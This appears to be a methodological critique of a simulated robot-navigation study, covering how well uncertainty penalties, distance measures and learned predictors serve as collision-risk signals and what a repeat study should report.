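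The negative correlation near moving obstacles is too weak to explain much. At −0.06, it accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation. Distinguishing it from zero would take more than 1,000 independent states, and successive states in one run are far from independent. Recording whether the extra collisions happened in narrow gaps or with moving obstacles would test Wang's explanation more directly.

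The paper also defines the regions incorrectly. It defines closeness as the negative of the shortest lidar reading, which can never be above zero, but counts a state as near an obstacle if its closeness is above 0.8. No state could meet that condition, so Wang must have used some other scale, and nobody can reproduce the split from the definition given.

The correlation also uses a different quantity from the one the planner uses. Wang averaged the uncertainty over 20 possible actions in each state, but the planner compares actions from the same state, and averaging removes the differences between them. Suppose uncertainty is higher near obstacles but the same for every action in a given state. It would correlate well with danger but wouldn't help the planner choose an action.

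How well a model's uncertainty tracks its own prediction error depends on the actions it is given. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.678 between ensemble disagreement and prediction error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. A planner that samples its candidate actions at random may therefore be relying on uncertainty where it is a poor guide to prediction error, let alone to collisions.

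### The proposed acceptance rule

Wang recommends testing every risk signal on held-out data and rejecting it if its absolute correlation with collisions is below 0.3 or its AUC is below 0.65. Testing first is good advice, but the rule has several weaknesses.

Because the correlation test uses the absolute value, a signal with a correlation of −0.5 would pass even though it is lowest where collisions are most likely. The AUC test would reject this signal, but only if the team decides beforehand whether high or low values indicate danger.

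Reversed signals occur in practice. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. Signals taken from the robots' own decision-making predicted collisions with AUCs of 0.301 to 0.673, several of them below 0.5. Reversing the signal with an AUC of 0.301 would raise its AUC to 0.699, enough to pass Wang's rule. But the direction varied between robots, so a signal that a team reversed for one robot could be wrong for another.

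The cut-offs also have little evidence behind them. Any AUC cut-off between 0.60 and 0.97 would separate Wang's three signals in the same way, so the study can't show that 0.65 is better than 0.90. All three results come from one simulated arena.

The correlation limit may even reject a useful signal, because correlation depends on the base rate. A collision ends the run, so if the 50,000 labelled steps came from the 200 training runs, at most 0.4% are collisions. At that rate, a predictor with an AUC of 0.97 and bell-shaped scores would have a correlation of about 0.17. That is too low to pass the rule, even though planning with Wang's learned predictor cut collisions from 26% to 14% or less.

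Finally, a signal that passes still needs fresh collision counts from runs in which the planner minimises it.

### Two nearly perfect signals

Minimum distance has an AUC of 1.00 largely because the proxy and the outcome label are almost the same quantity. In Wang's simulation, a collision means the robot comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle's surface, and the lidar measures the distance to that surface. The AUC confirms that the simulated lidar works, but it doesn't show whether distance would predict collisions on a real robot, whose lidar might miss a glass panel.

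A signal close to the definition of the outcome is an advantage when the planner uses it. Wang's planner still has to predict where the robot will go, and it treats moving obstacles as stationary for all 10 steps. The large fall in collisions shows that the signal helped despite the resulting errors.

This result doesn't show that measured signals are better than uncertainty in general, because the planner also had more information when it used measured signals. It calculated distances along a route from the obstacles' current positions, while its cost function with the uncertainty penalty had no term for obstacles.

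The learned predictor's AUC of 0.97 is harder to explain. According to the paper, the predictor's inputs are the robot's position, heading, speeds and next action. None of these gives the positions of the obstacles, which change in every run. Either the predictor had other inputs, or it picked up on something else that tends to come before a collision. A test on entirely new runs, with the inputs listed in full, would help show which.

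### Evidence from other planners

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) also supports the claim that prediction error is a poor guide to planning. It compared 55 world models in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door. Total prediction error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, while error in the facts that mattered for the task, such as the position of the key, had a correlation of −0.84. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded in 97% and 37% of runs.

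*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits prediction error into a part shared by all candidate actions and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting the smaller part improved the ranking of actions more. This fits the navigation study's own theory that a model can be wrong about every route by the same amount and still choose the best one. In a separate experiment with another model, however, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks.

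The evidence on uncertainty is more mixed. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, simulated a robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. They tested each safety filter from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Safety filter | Failures | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% |
| Avoids failures that a classifier recognises | 30% | 1% |
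| Avoids uncertain situations, trained only on successful runs | 28% | 1% |
| Avoids both recognised failures and uncertain situations | 20% | 8% |

Here uncertainty was useful even without the classifier. One likely reason is that a model trained only on successes has no data on failures, so its uncertainty rises near them. In the navigation task, the models may have been less uncertain around obstacles than in open spaces. Seo and colleagues also used held-out data to set a threshold for uncertainty, instead of adding uncertainty to a cost function.

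The methods that made uncertainty penalties popular also use them differently. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts uncertainty from a predicted reward and proves that the true total reward is at least as high as the penalised prediction if the uncertainty is never smaller than the model's error. The penalty is meant to guard against errors in the predicted reward, so it can help prevent collisions only if that reward accounts for them. Wang's planner had no predicted collision cost for the penalty to correct.

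Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add uncertainty to a predicted safety cost and adjust its weight after each real run:

new weight = old weight + α × (measured cost − permitted cost)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. The rule assumes that a larger penalty makes the robot safer. If the penalty caused collisions, as Wang suspects, the rule would increase it further each time collisions rose.

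In the simulated arena Wang used, uncertainty was a poor substitute for a collision cost, and signals based on distance worked much better. The results don't show that uncertainty is useless alongside a collision cost, or that an AUC above 0.65 makes a signal safe to use.

### What a repeat should report

- **Changed outcomes.** For each penalty, the report should give the number of runs that went from safe to collision and the number that went the other way. Without pairing, a test would need about 510 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 26% to 34%.
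- **Equivalence in collisions.** The TOST margin should be in percentage points of collisions, and the comparison should include the ensemble.
- **Differences between actions.** The team should simulate many candidate actions from the same starting state and check whether the more uncertain ones collide more often.
- **A fairer use of uncertainty.** One group of runs should use a predicted collision cost alone, and another should add uncertainty to it.
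- **Intervals by region.** Each correlation and AUC needs an interval that resamples whole runs, along with a definition of the region that others can apply.

The team should also choose its tests in advance and stand by their results, even when another analysis looks better. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which repeats earlier work on a robot's world model, did this. It tested whether ensemble disagreement predicts model error better than the size of the movement the model predicts, a signal that needs no extra computation. On whole trajectories, the test chosen in advance used Pearson correlation and gave ensemble disagreement an advantage of 0.14, too small for the sample to confirm. Rank correlation gave it a clear advantage of 0.31, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.40. The paper reports both results but bases its verdict on the planned test, which was inconclusive.
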